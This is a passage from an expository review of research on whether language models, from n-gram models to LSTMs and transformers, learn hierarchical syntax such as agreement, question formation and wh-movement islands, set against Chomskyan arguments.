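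Futrell and Mahowald cite the 2011 article by Berwick and colleagues as sceptical that recurrent networks "could ever be much more powerful than bigram models", which is a stronger claim than the article makes. Berwick and colleagues' finding concerns one type of question, and they warned that it would be easy to overstate. They left open how a network would deal with harder questions, such as "Is the boy who was holding his plate crying?" Reali and Christiansen's categories could not represent that problem, because they treated "is", "was" and all other verbs alike.

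The 2011 article does show low expectations of the networks, since it treats as unsurprising that a design meant to extract sequential patterns had found this one. But its experiment cannot show that the networks were incapable of learning more. If neighbouring words are enough to predict what comes next, training does little to make a network learn anything else. Elman's later networks had to match verbs with distant subjects, a task that bigrams cannot solve.

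The difference matters because the 2015 argument relies on this work. Everaert and colleagues mention "a handful of other efforts" to explain structure dependence, including Reali and Christiansen's, and say the 2011 article showed that they fail. That is fair for the bigram model, but the article showed only that one success by the networks proved very little.

### Google Translate in June 2015

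To illustrate the trouble with "string linguistics", Everaert and colleagues turned to Google Translate, which they tried on 8 June 2015. Systems of this kind were phrase-based. They divided a sentence into short stretches of words, looked up each stretch in a table built from existing translations, and put the pieces together. To translate a Dutch sentence *D*, such a system searches for the English sentence *E* with the highest value of

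*P*(*E*) × *P*(*D*|*E*)

The first factor measures how probable *E* is as English and comes from an n-gram model. The second measures how well *E* matches the original.

The French sentence "La pomme mange le garçon" means "The apple eats the boy", but Google Translate produced "the boy eats the apple". Suppose the language model assigns the sensible sentence 10,000 times the probability of the absurd one, and the absurd one matches the French 500 times better. When the two factors are multiplied, the sensible but wrong translation scores 20 times higher.

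This was a real error, but an odd example of a failure to capture hierarchy. French and English use the same word order here, so a program that translated one word at a time would have got it right. The system went wrong because it gave too much weight to what people usually write about boys and apples. That fits Chomsky's objection about knowledge of the world better than it fits an objection about syntax trees.

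The Dutch example is better. Google Translate turned "De man van mijn tante kust de vrouw" into "The husband of my aunt kissing the woman", which is nearly right. When Everaert and his co-authors made it a question, "Kust de man van mijn tante de vrouw?", it produced "Shore man of my aunt's wife?" instead of "Is the husband of my aunt kissing the woman?" "Kust" can mean either "kisses" or "coast", and they suggest that the system had no entry for "kust de man" and so used the more common match. It also failed to treat "de man van mijn tante" as a single phrase and the subject of the sentence.

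Google began to replace the phrase-based system with a neural network in 2016. A neural translator has no table of phrases, so a gap in one can no longer cause an error like "shore". It computes vectors from the whole source sentence and produces the translation one word at a time, so each word it chooses can depend on every word of the original and on the translation so far.

The examples therefore provide evidence about a method that Google was about to abandon, not about its successor. Correct translations from a current system would also be weak evidence, because the sentences were published with their correct translations in 2015. A fair retest would need new sentences that pose the same difficulties.

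Everaert and his co-authors accepted the "phrase book" approach to machine translation as a business solution, but objected to treating it as a theory of language. They did not predict that machine translation would stay bad. They wrote that the phrase book was "still not dense enough", which allows that more data might fix particular sentences. But they did predict that applying statistical tools to huge collections of text to explain parasitic gaps, a rare construction in which one displaced phrase belongs in two places, "will not work".

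### Learning from strings and storing strings

The second step of the argument, that statistical methods work on strings, could mean either that the learner's input consists of strings or that what the learner learns is limited to strings.

An n-gram model fits both descriptions because it is a table of counts for short strings. It cannot represent "the book I did not buy" as a phrase, so it can get the "anybody" rule right only by luck. Everaert and colleagues are correct about this kind of model, and about any proposal that restricts itself to "just linear order".

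A neural network trained on text learns from statistics over word strings, but this does not imply that it cannot capture sentence structure. Klein and Manning's parser, which learned to produce trees from strings of word categories, had already shown this by 2004. Like the probabilistic grammars that Chater and Manning described, it was both statistical and hierarchical.

Everaert and his co-authors do have an argument that applies to the input. Consider all the strings that consist of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, such as *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*. Two small grammars produce exactly these strings:

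| | Rules | Structure of *aabb* |
|---|---|---|
| First grammar | S → *a* B, B → S *b*, S → *a b* | [*a* [[*a b*] *b*]] |
| Second grammar | S → A *b*, A → *a* S, S → *a b* |  *b*] |

*aab* is a phrase in the second grammar but not in the first. Linguists say the two grammars have the same weak generative capacity, because they produce the same strings, but differ in strong generative capacity, because they assign different structures to those strings. No collection of these strings, however large, can show which grammar produced it.

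This shows that strings alone do not determine structure, but a learner trained on strings may still end up with one structure or the other because of its inductive bias. The same must be true of children, who also hear words one after another, although intonation and the situation give them further clues. Even if the child's bias is innate and specific to language, that does not establish what a network can represent.

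There is also direct evidence that networks trained on text store more than strings. McCoy and his co-authors could change which noun an adjective described by editing the internal vectors of GPT-OSS, so the model must have recorded that link separately from the word itself. A table of word sequences contains nothing that could be edited in this way, though the result is not yet evidence of c-command.

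### The "String Statistics Strawman"

Futrell and Mahowald call the mistaken inference the "String Statistics Strawman" because its target has little in common with current models. In their reconstruction, critics start from the view that language is a formal system that builds structures. They then note that language models, like the old n-gram models, learn from the statistics of strings, and that Chomsky showed such statistics to be inadequate. They conclude that language models cannot model language in this sense. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people learn language from sound, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only patterns of sound.

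Their immediate target was a commentary on their own article. The commentary, *Large language models are not about natural language*, was by Johan Bolhuis, who also co-wrote *Structures, Not Strings*, and three colleagues. Bolhuis and his colleagues describe large language models as probabilistic models that analyse "flattened" strings of words. They say such models are nothing new, since the mathematician Andrey Markov published a probabilistic analysis of the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. They contrast the models' probabilistic nature with the recursive system in the human mind, although probabilistic grammars can be recursive too.

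The charge is fair to this commentary, which applies an argument about n-gram models to neural networks without showing that the networks share that limit. It is less fair to the 2015 article, which attacked "big data" methods in general but used phrase-based translation as its worked example and did not discuss neural language models. The article's argument holds for the systems it described, and fails only if "statistical" includes every system that learns from text.

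Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have a better reply, which Berwick and colleagues set out in 2011. A grammar not only separates grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones but also pairs strings with meanings, and it excludes many meanings that would make sense. For example, "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It cannot mean "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", although that is also a reasonable question.

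They give many examples of such limits:

- In "Darcy is easy to please", Darcy is the one who gets pleased. In "Darcy is eager to please", Darcy does the pleasing. The two sentences have the same sequence of word categories.
- "The senator called the donor from Texas" can mean that the donor was from Texas or that the call was. It cannot mean that the senator was from Texas.
- "The child seems sleeping" is bad English, but speakers know that it means "The child seems to be sleeping" and not "The child seems sleepy".

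From this point of view, a speaker knows how many meanings each string has, and a string with no acceptable meaning is just the case where that number is zero. A model could give every good string a higher probability than every bad one and still not capture whether a good string has one meaning or several. Neither the bigram model, which only had to choose between two strings, nor Pereira's model was ever tested on this knowledge.

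Tests that compare only the probabilities of sentences do have the gap this reply describes. But the reply does not show that a network trained on strings can learn only about strings, because text also contains evidence about meaning. Answers follow questions, and later sentences depend on what earlier ones meant, so learning which meanings are possible helps a network predict text. Futrell and Mahowald point to the long, coherent conversations that people can now have with language models, which would be hard to explain if the models regularly got wrong who did what to whom. But fluent conversation is only weak evidence that a model has learned any particular rule, since the most plausible meaning is usually also the right one.

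Berwick and his co-authors give an example of a sentence whose most plausible reading is one that English grammar does not allow. "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" sounds as if it should be about a hiker who was lost, but it can only be about a hiker who lost something, perhaps a race, and whom somebody kept walking in circles. A system that relied on plausibility would choose the wrong reading.

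## Whether networks learn rules that depend on sentence structure

*Structures, Not Strings* (2015) drew its examples from systems that look up short sequences of words. Researchers had already tested small recurrent networks on rules that refer to phrases, as Elman did with relative clauses. In 2016, a much larger study tested networks on subject-verb agreement in more than a million sentences of natural text. It cites the 2015 article for the view that such rules depend on hierarchy.

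### What the probability of a sentence measures

A language model outputs probabilities and does not label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Researchers usually convert the probabilities into surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

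On this scale, GPT-2 assigns about 49 bits to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and about 55 to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired." Futrell and Mahowald point out that even an ideal statistical model would fail such a comparison, because predicting text well also depends on how common each word is and what people tend to write about.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate these influences. They treat a string *s* as an attempt to express a message *m*, which may or may not contain a grammatical error:

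*P*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*|*m*, *g*) × *P*(*g*|*m*) × *P*(*m*)

Here *g* indicates whether the string follows the grammar, and the sum runs over all messages and both values of *g*. Suppose, using invented figures, that people write about one moon emerging 100 times as often as about several, and wrongly drop the "s" from "emerges" one time in 50. The ungrammatical "The moon emerge" will then appear about twice as often as the grammatical "The moons emerge". GPT-2 does give "The moons emerge" the higher surprisal.

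Both sentences in a minimal pair express the same message, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", so any difference in probability should come mainly from the error. Because the sentences are identical up to the verb, researchers can compare the surprisal of the verb alone. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.2 and "is" a probability of 0.05 (again invented), the surprisals are 2.3 and 4.3 bits, and the model passes.

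"Is" and "are" are not equally common, however, so researchers also test singular subjects, as in "The key to the cabinets is". Futrell and Mahowald show results for GPT-2 on sentences of this kind. GPT-2 always gave the right verb the higher probability after plural subjects, but did so only 79% of the time after singular ones. They also compared the probability of each verb after singular and plural subjects. "Is" was always more probable after a singular subject, and "are" was more probable after a plural subject in 95% of cases. The subject therefore affected GPT-2's predictions in nearly every sentence, including some in which the wrong verb was more probable. People pick the right verb in sentences of this kind 85% of the time.

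Critics, among them the linguist Evelina Leivada, object that people can judge a sentence without seeing the other half of its minimal pair. If probability reflected grammar, they argue, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that even a model with perfect knowledge of grammar would have no such threshold, because a grammatical sentence with an unlikely message can be less probable than an ungrammatical sentence with a likely one. In 280,000 English and Chinese pairs, they found the overlap in probability that their formula predicts, and the differences in probability within pairs correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. This is a good defence of minimal pairs, but it does not show that a model can judge a single sentence as people do.

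Asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical also tests its ability to answer questions about grammar. According to *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), GPT-4 is better than people at judging whether sentences follow standard grammar. Models trained only to predict text appear unable to give such judgements, although the probabilities they assign distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A wrong answer may therefore reflect difficulty with the question rather than with the grammar.

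### Agreement with a distant subject

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural from the words before it in the sentence. They trained it on about 121,500 Wikipedia sentences, without marking the subjects, and tested it on another 1.21 million.

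The network was wrong only 0.83% of the time, but most of the sentences were easy. Even a network given only the common nouns, in order, was wrong just 4.2% of the time. The hard sentences contain attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to about 6%. With four attractors it reached 17.6%, while the nouns-only network's error rate went as high as 84%. The full network must have used words such as "of" and "that" to find the right noun. It did worst when such clues were missing, getting 25% of sentences like "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill" wrong.

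Linzen and colleagues had trained this network only on agreement. When they trained another only to predict the next word, it did worse than chance on the harder sentences. One of the best large language models of the time made more than five times as many errors on those sentences as the network trained on agreement. They concluded that predicting words does not teach a network rules of this kind, which was close to what Everaert and his co-authors would have expected.

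Two years later, Linzen helped overturn that conclusion. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained larger LSTMs solely to predict the next word in Wikipedia text in four languages. They tested agreement only where at least three words separated the two words that had to agree.

They also removed clues from meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. The researchers replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words with random words of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", and the network had to give "finds" a higher probability than "find". They compared the network with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before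 it.

| Correct choices | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, real sentences | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| 5-gram model, real sentences | 63.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| 5-gram model, nonsense sentences | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |

On nonsense sentences, the 5-gram model did about as well as a program that always picks the more common of the two forms. The LSTMs lost some accuracy when they could not use meaning, but they kept most of it. The low English score is based on only 41 real sentences, some of which are ambiguous. For example, both "need" and "needs" are possible after "if you have any questions or".

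Gulordava and colleagues also repeated the 2016 experiment with their best network and got better results than Linzen's group had. The earlier failure seems to have come from the particular networks and their training, not from next-word prediction itself.

### How far shallow cues go

The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or BLiMP, extended this kind of test to 12 areas of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which a program generated from templates. In *BLiMP* (2019), GPT-2 got the highest overall score and a 5-gram model the lowest. Because the 5-gram model did poorly in every area, the paper concluded that a model probably cannot pass the benchmark using only nearby words.

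That holds for the benchmark as a whole, but Futrell and Mahowald concede that an n-gram model does fairly well on some parts of it, because BLiMP does not control for how common the word sequences in each pair are. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) adds that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in their structure. A neural network might also pass those parts by relying on common word sequences, much as Reali and Christiansen's bigram model relied on "who is".

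One way to check is to look at the pairs that an n-gram model gets wrong. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) did this for words such as "ever" and "anymore", which belong to the same class as the "anybody" in Everaert's example. Most of these words need a negative word or a similar trigger, such as a question. The researchers made 12,866 pairs by taking sentences from real text in 33 languages and removing or replacing the trigger, so that a sentence like "She does not drink milk anymore" became "She drinks milk anymore". Native speakers found faults in 30% of a sample of the English pairs, and the researchers then corrected or discarded the faulty ones.

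| Model | Pairs the 5-gram model gets right | Pairs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 92.5% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Average of 12 multilingual models | 94.5% | 87.7% |

If the neural models had relied on the same cues as the 5-gram model, they would have failed on the pairs in the last column. They did worse on those pairs, but the gap was small for the largest models. On English, the 5-gram model got 62.3% of the pairs right, while every multilingual model got more than 98%.

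These pairs test only part of the rule that Everaert and his co-authors described. The pairs in BLiMPPI remove the negative word, so a model could pass by learning only that "anymore" needs one somewhere in the sentence. "The book I did not buy appealed to anybody", by contrast, has a negative word in the wrong place.

### Training sets without the decisive sentences

A stricter method controls the training data. Researchers train the network on sentences that fit two rules equally well, one based on phrases and the other on word order, and then test it on sentences where the rules give different answers. The network cannot succeed by recalling similar examples, and the word-order rule always gives the wrong answer.

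McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, applied this method to the rule behind "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" They trained networks to turn statements into questions in a miniature version of English with 66 words. The training set included "the newt can confuse my yak who will sleep". Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front gives a question that begins with "can". For "the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak", moving the first auxiliary wrongly puts "will" at the front, while moving the main clause's auxiliary correctly puts "can" there. During training, the networks copied statements like this one but never turned them into questions.

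The researchers trained 1,200 networks, 100 for each combination of six designs and two versions of the language. Even the best design produced only about 13% of the withheld questions entirely correctly, so the researchers looked at the first word, which shows the auxiliary the network had moved. Networks of the same design often behaved very differently, although only their random starting weights differed. All six designs moved the main auxiliary more often in the version where auxiliaries agreed with their subjects ("does" or "do") than in the version without agreement ("can" or "will"). Agreement gives a learner extra evidence about which verb belongs to which noun.

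Only one of the six designs, a GRU (another improved recurrent network) with attention added, strongly favoured the main auxiliary. Later studies found that transformers trained in this way also failed, but that a transformer trained as a language model succeeded if training continued long after it had mastered the training set.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced the difference to the training goal. A language model learns to predict every word of the statement and then every word of the question. In the usual set-up for translation, the network reads the statement, and training corrects only its errors in the question. The researchers also tried prefix language modelling, a variant of this set-up that uses a single network for both sentences, and trained other networks only to name the right auxiliary or to fill in blanks.

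All five methods were nearly perfect on sentences like those in training, but only the language models did well on the withheld questions. They chose the right auxiliary about 75% of the time on average over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. The table combines these results with those from 2018.

| Network | Training goal | Auxiliary moved in the withheld questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | produce the question | no clear preference |
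| GRU | produce the question | almost always the first |
| GRU with attention | produce the question | usually the main one |
| LSTM, with or without attention | produce the question | the first, in most runs |
| Transformer | produce the question | often the wrong one |
| GRU | predict every word | usually the main one |
| Transformer | predict every word | the main one about 75% of the time |

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the comparison with passives, changes of tense, simple agreement and German questions. Some of the other training objectives led networks to learn the structure-dependent rule on individual tasks, but only language modelling did so consistently. Prefix language modelling came closest. In 12-layer networks trained this way on English questions, three of the five runs were perfect, though the average was only 60%.

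The training sentences for the agreement task included some in which another noun comes between subject and verb, such as "my zebra by the yak swims", although Futrell and Mahowald describe the subject and verb as always adjacent. In these sentences both nouns had the same number, so the verb could agree with either. The test used sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swims", where the nouns differ in number. The transformers got nearly all of these right, whereas a network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get them all wrong.

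### Why predicting every word favours hierarchy

Ahuja and his co-authors looked for an explanation using the method that Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier had applied to speech to children. They compared a grammar in which the verb agrees with its subject to one in which it agrees with the nearest noun. They scored both grammars for simplicity and fit on two training sets, a varied one with 120 sentence patterns and a simpler one with 12. As before, scores closer to zero are better.

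| Grammar | 120 patterns | 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free, verb agrees with its subject | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular, verb agrees with the nearest noun | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of all patterns | −5,141 | −311 |
| One-state, any word may follow any other | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the context-free grammar is the best choice because it can reuse its rules for phrases, so it needs only 38 rules, compared with 63 for the regular grammar. Transformers trained on this set followed the hierarchical rule. With 12 patterns, the one-state grammar is the best choice because so little variety doesn't justify the added complexity of a grammar with phrases. Transformers trained on this smaller set showed no preference between the subject and the nearest noun.

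This suggests why the training goal matters. If a network only has to form questions, moving the first auxiliary is the simpler rule. But a network that must predict every word has to account for the structure of whole sentences, which is simpler to do with phrases. The explanation is plausible, but the direct comparison covers only two training sets, both for agreement.

The experiments count against the view that a learner must be restricted to hierarchical rules to learn one. They are weaker evidence that networks learn as children do. Nearly all children form such questions correctly, whereas some of the networks learned the wrong rule because of their starting weights. The training sentences also all came from phrase-structure grammars, and the transformers went through the sentences for the question task 24 times. Ordinary speech to children is messier, so learning from it is a harder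 test.

### Trees and rules inside the networks

Manning and Chater had doubted that network models would scale. In 2019 Manning and John Hewitt introduced the structural probe to look for syntax inside such models. A probe is a simple program meant to recover some property of a sentence from a network's internal vectors.

The structural probe looks for trees in which each word has a link to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the verb "rust" is one link away from "keys" and two links away from "cabinet", although "cabinet" stands right next to it. The probe measures the distance between two words as

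*d* = ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the network's vectors for the two words and *B* is a table of numbers that stays the same for all sentences. Hewitt and Manning adjusted *B* on hand-parsed sentences until the distances matched the number of links as closely as possible. Applied to new sentences, the probe recovered much of their trees from the vectors of BERT and of an earlier recurrent model, ELMo. It did much worse with vectors from comparison models that had not learned to combine words.

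In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) used an even simpler probe to look for grammaticality itself. They averaged a model's vectors for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, then took the direction from the ungrammatical average to the grammatical one. The probe classifies a new sentence by how far its vector extends in that direction. They fitted most probes to 1,600 sentences and examined 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights.

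Probes clearly separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of these models. Probes fitted to one kind of error also worked on many others and, to some degree, in other languages. Differences in properties such as plausibility and truth could not fully explain the separation. This partly answers the complaint about minimal pairs, because the probe classifies each sentence on its own, but the researchers still needed labelled sentences to fit it.

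A probe by itself cannot show that a network uses the information the probe finds. For example, among the question-forming networks of 2018, GRUs without attention moved the first auxiliary almost every time. Yet when McCoy and colleagues trained a probe on the vector in which these GRUs stored each statement, it identified the main auxiliary well. The vector contained the information needed for the right answer, but the networks' output did not depend on it in the right way.

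To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its output changes. Ahuja and his co-authors switched off some of a transformer's attention heads, the parts that each carry out one attention operation. Partway through training, the transformer chose the right auxiliary in only 30% of the withheld questions. When they switched off one selection of heads, without changing the weights, it chose correctly in 100% of them. With a different selection switched off, it was wrong on every withheld question but still perfect on sentences like those in training.

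The transformer therefore contained both rules. The same procedure found neither rule in networks with random weights, so the procedure itself had not created them. Both rules remained for most of the training, even as the network as a whole came to follow the hierarchical one. When the researchers added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find the word-order rule. A network that does well on a test may therefore still contain a shortcut alongside the right rule, unless its training data include examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

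Work on larger models supports the same conclusion. Li and Kim summarise studies in which a small number of units accounted for a model's preference for grammatical sentences in areas such as agreement. McCoy later edited the structure stored in GPT-OSS, switching an adjective from one noun to another, and this changed the model's answers.

### Languages other than English

Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that most tests of grammar in language models have used English or a handful of other languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) covers 101 languages with 128,321 pairs, all of which test whether verbs or participles agree with their subjects. A program made the pairs by changing word forms in hand-parsed text, but it first had to check that agreement was obligatory. In Turkish, for instance, a plural subject usually takes a singular verb, so changing the verb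 from plural to singular does not produce an error.

The two best large multilingual models, Llama 3 (70 billion weights) and Gemma 3 (27 billion), both averaged 90.2%. They scored about 99% on English but only 81.1% and 78.3%, respectively, on the languages rarest online. Further training as chatbots lowered the models' scores. Attractors reduced the models' confidence in the right form, as in the 2016 study, but distance alone did not.

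Jumelet and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a family of small models that each learned a single language from at most a gigabyte of text. These averaged 93.8% on the 70 languages they cover, slightly more than Gemma's 93.2% and Llama's 92.6% on the same languages. Networks can clearly learn agreement in these languages. The large models' weakness seems to come from having seen too little of each language or from having to handle so many at once.

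Agreement with the subject is one of the easier tests, and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes MultiBLiMP, which tests it, as fairly simple. The paper also notes that models in a 2023 evaluation scored as low as 17% on some Japanese sentences with links between distant words, compared with 50% for guessing. *M-GATE* (2026), a newer benchmark in 30 languages, mainly tests phenomena that English lacks, so that a model cannot rely on what it has learned from English.

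The strongest counterexample comes from Icelandic. In "Hún er góður læknir" ("She is a good doctor"), the adjective "góður" is masculine because it agrees with the noun "læknir", which is masculine even when the doctor is a woman. The feminine "góð", which would match "she", is wrong. In the 2026 commentary *Linguistics Should Not Stop Worrying About Languages Other Than English*, Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson report that native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences of this type and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The most accurate language model scored 57%, and almost all the others scored below chance, often because they favoured agreement with the subject.

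The pattern is common and consistent. Ármannsson and colleagues found no exceptions in a large collection of Icelandic text. They estimate that children master it from no more than twenty million words, whereas the largest Icelandic collection online has about 2.6 billion. They also point out that English speakers often make mistakes in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", which makes English agreement a less demanding standard. Judgement tasks can understate what a model has learned, but that would not explain why so many models favoured the wrong form.

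The results show that success in English does not guarantee success in other languages, even on rules that speakers follow without exception. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and other evidence suggests that some networks can handle Icelandic. The multilingual models averaged 77.7% on Icelandic, their hardest language in BLiMPPI, but two of the larger ones reached 93.6%, and a small Goldfish model trained only on Icelandic reached 91.5%. However, Güven and colleagues tested words like "ever", so their results do not show whether these models have learned the agreement pattern that the earlier ones got wrong.

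## Whether networks learn wh-movement and its limits

Subject-verb agreement links two words that both appear in the sentence, while a question such as "Which book did John read?" links a phrase to an empty position. "Which book" comes first, but listeners understand it as the object of "read", the position that "the book" has in "John read the book". Linguists call this displacement wh-movement, after words like "who", "what" and "which". They call the displaced phrase the filler and the empty position the gap.

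Everaert and colleagues derive such sentences from a structure that contains the filler twice, roughly "which book John read which book". Speakers pronounce only the higher copy in the tree. As evidence for the silent copy, they cite the contraction of "want to" to "wanna". "Who do you want to persuade?" can become "Who do you wanna persuade?", but "Who do you want to persuade the biologist?" cannot become "Who do you wanna persuade the biologist?" In the question about the biologist, "who" is the subject of "persuade", so its silent copy stands between "want" and "to" and blocks the contraction.

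A gap can be any number of clauses away from its filler, as in "I know who the footman believed the countess offended". But some parts of a sentence cannot contain a gap whose filler is outside them. The linguist John Ross described many of these parts in 1967 and called them islands. A relative clause is an island, which is why "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured" is bad English.

A parasitic gap is a gap inside an island that becomes acceptable because the same filler has another gap elsewhere. In "Guess which politician your interest in clearly appeals to", "which politician" belongs both after "in" and after "to". The gap after "in" is inside the subject of a clause, which is usually an island, and is acceptable only because of the gap after "to". Without that second gap, the sentence is bad, as in "Guess which politician your interest in clearly appeals to Jane".

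### The cars and the mechanics

Everaert and his co-authors give another example, based on the sentence "They asked if the mechanics fixed the cars." A listener can ask "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" but not "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" The second question expresses a reasonable thought, but a speaker has to phrase it in a roundabout way. They conclude that efficient internal computation takes priority over efficient communication in language, and so language is not designed for communication.

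The group did not offer this pair as a challenge to statistical learning. Its plainest claim against corpus statistics is that parasitic gaps are "virtually absent from the empirical record" even though speakers know how they work.

The cars and mechanics still look like a ready-made test for a language model, but the pair would be a poor one by itself. The bad question contains the rare sequence "if fixed", so a model could reject it without keeping track of the filler. A better test would add the same two questions with "say" in place of "ask if":

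| | With "say" | With "ask if" |
|---|---|---|
| About the cars | How many cars did they say the mechanics fixed? | How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed? |
| About the mechanics | How many mechanics did they say fixed the cars? | How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars? |

"How many mechanics did they say fixed the cars?" is good English, even though "say fixed" is also an unusual sequence. A model that rejects any verb without a subject in front of it would wrongly reject this question too. Even success on all four questions would not prove much, because a model could pass by learning that "if" needs a subject soon after it.

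The supposedly good question is also doubtful, because it moves "how many cars" out of an if-clause, and many speakers find such questions awkward. Everaert and his co-authors give no ratings from speakers for either question. Later test sets treat very similar sentences as ungrammatical. *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2021), for example, lists "I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted yesterday" as a bad sentence. A model that gave the question about the cars a low probability might therefore be right. A fair test would require only that it give the question about the mechanics a lower probability still.

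### A test with four sentences

Wilcox and colleagues based their method on two facts about English. A gap needs a filler, and a filler needs a gap. They made four versions of each sentence, with and without a filler and with and without a gap, and measured the model's surprisal at the point where the gap either appears or does not. The surprisals in this example are invented:

| | Filler | No filler |
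|---|---|---|
| Gap | I know what the lion devoured **yesterday**: 3 bits | I know that the lion devoured **yesterday** (bad): 9 bits |
| No gap | I know what the lion devoured **the gazelle** yesterday (bad): 8 bits | I know that the lion devoured **the gazelle** yesterday: 5 bits |

Changing "that" to "what" makes "yesterday" 6 bits less surprising, because the missing object now has an explanation. It makes "the gazelle" 3 bits more surprising, because the model was expecting a gap there. The combined effect is

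(3 − 9) − (8 − 5) = −9

Each subtraction compares the same words in two contexts, so the difference in frequency between "yesterday" and "the gazelle" does not affect the score. A model that has not linked fillers to gaps should score about 0. A model that has linked them should also score about 0 when the gap is inside an island, because a filler outside the island cannot be linked to a gap inside it. The researchers looked for a strongly negative score in ordinary sentences and a score closer to 0 in islands.

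A filler should affect "the gazelle" less than it affects "yesterday", since the sentence could still be grammatical if a gap comes later, as in "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle with".

### What the networks had learned about fillers

Wilcox and colleagues tested two LSTMs and two transformers, with a 5-gram model for comparison. One LSTM was the Wikipedia-trained network that Gulordava and her colleagues had tested on agreement, and the other came from Google.

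| Network | Type | Training text | Island types learned, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulordava's | LSTM | 90 million tokens | 5 |
| Google's | LSTM | about 1 billion words | 7 |
| GPT-2 | transformer | about 8 billion tokens | 5 |
| GPT-3 | transformer | about 114 billion words | 7 |

All four networks linked fillers to gaps, whether the gap was a subject, an object or the object of a preposition, but the 5-gram model did not. In a collection of newspaper text, subject gaps were about twice as common as object gaps, yet every network except GPT-3 responded most strongly to object gaps, so the networks were not simply reproducing how often each kind of gap occurs.

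The researchers then tested whether the networks respected c-command, the relation that also determines where "anybody" can appear. A simplified example is "The fact that Ann knows who the witness surprised shocked the jury". "Who" c-commands the gap after "surprised" but nothing in the main clause, so "The fact that Ann knows who the witness warned the jury shocked yesterday" is ungrammatical. A network that had learned only to predict a gap somewhere after "who" would accept both. In all four networks, the filler's effect shrank or reversed when the gap was in the main clause.

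The gap in the main clause is also further from the filler, so distance might explain the result. To check this, the researchers put up to five clauses between filler and gap in grammatical sentences. The filler still had an effect at every depth, although the effect weakened. When they compared the two experiments, they found that the gap's position in the tree had an effect beyond that of distance for every network except GPT-3. Sentences this deep are rare. A collection of about 100,000 parsed sentences from speech to children contains only nine with four layers of embedded clauses.

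### Seven kinds of island

The main experiment covered seven kinds of island. An island effect here means the filler had a significantly smaller effect inside the island than in a matching sentence without an island.

| Island | Bad ending for "I know …" | Networks with an island effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct, such as a clause with "after" | what the patron got mad after the librarian placed on the wrong shelf | all four |
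| Noun with a relative clause | what the actress bought the painting that depicted yesterday | all four |
| One half of a pair joined by "and" | what the man bought the painting and at the antique shop | all four |
| Clause with "whether" | who Alex said whether your friend insulted yesterday | all four |
| Subject | who the painting by fetched a high price | all but Gulordava's |
| Modifier at the start of a noun phrase | how expensive you bought car last week | all but GPT-2 |
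| Clause used as a subject | who for the seniors to defeat will be trivial | Google's and GPT-3 |

In total, the networks succeeded in 24 of 28 tests. The estimated island effects ranged from 1.3 to 9.3 bits and were largest in pairs joined by "and". Training on more text did not reliably help, since GPT-2 learned no more island types than an LSTM trained on about a ninetieth as much.

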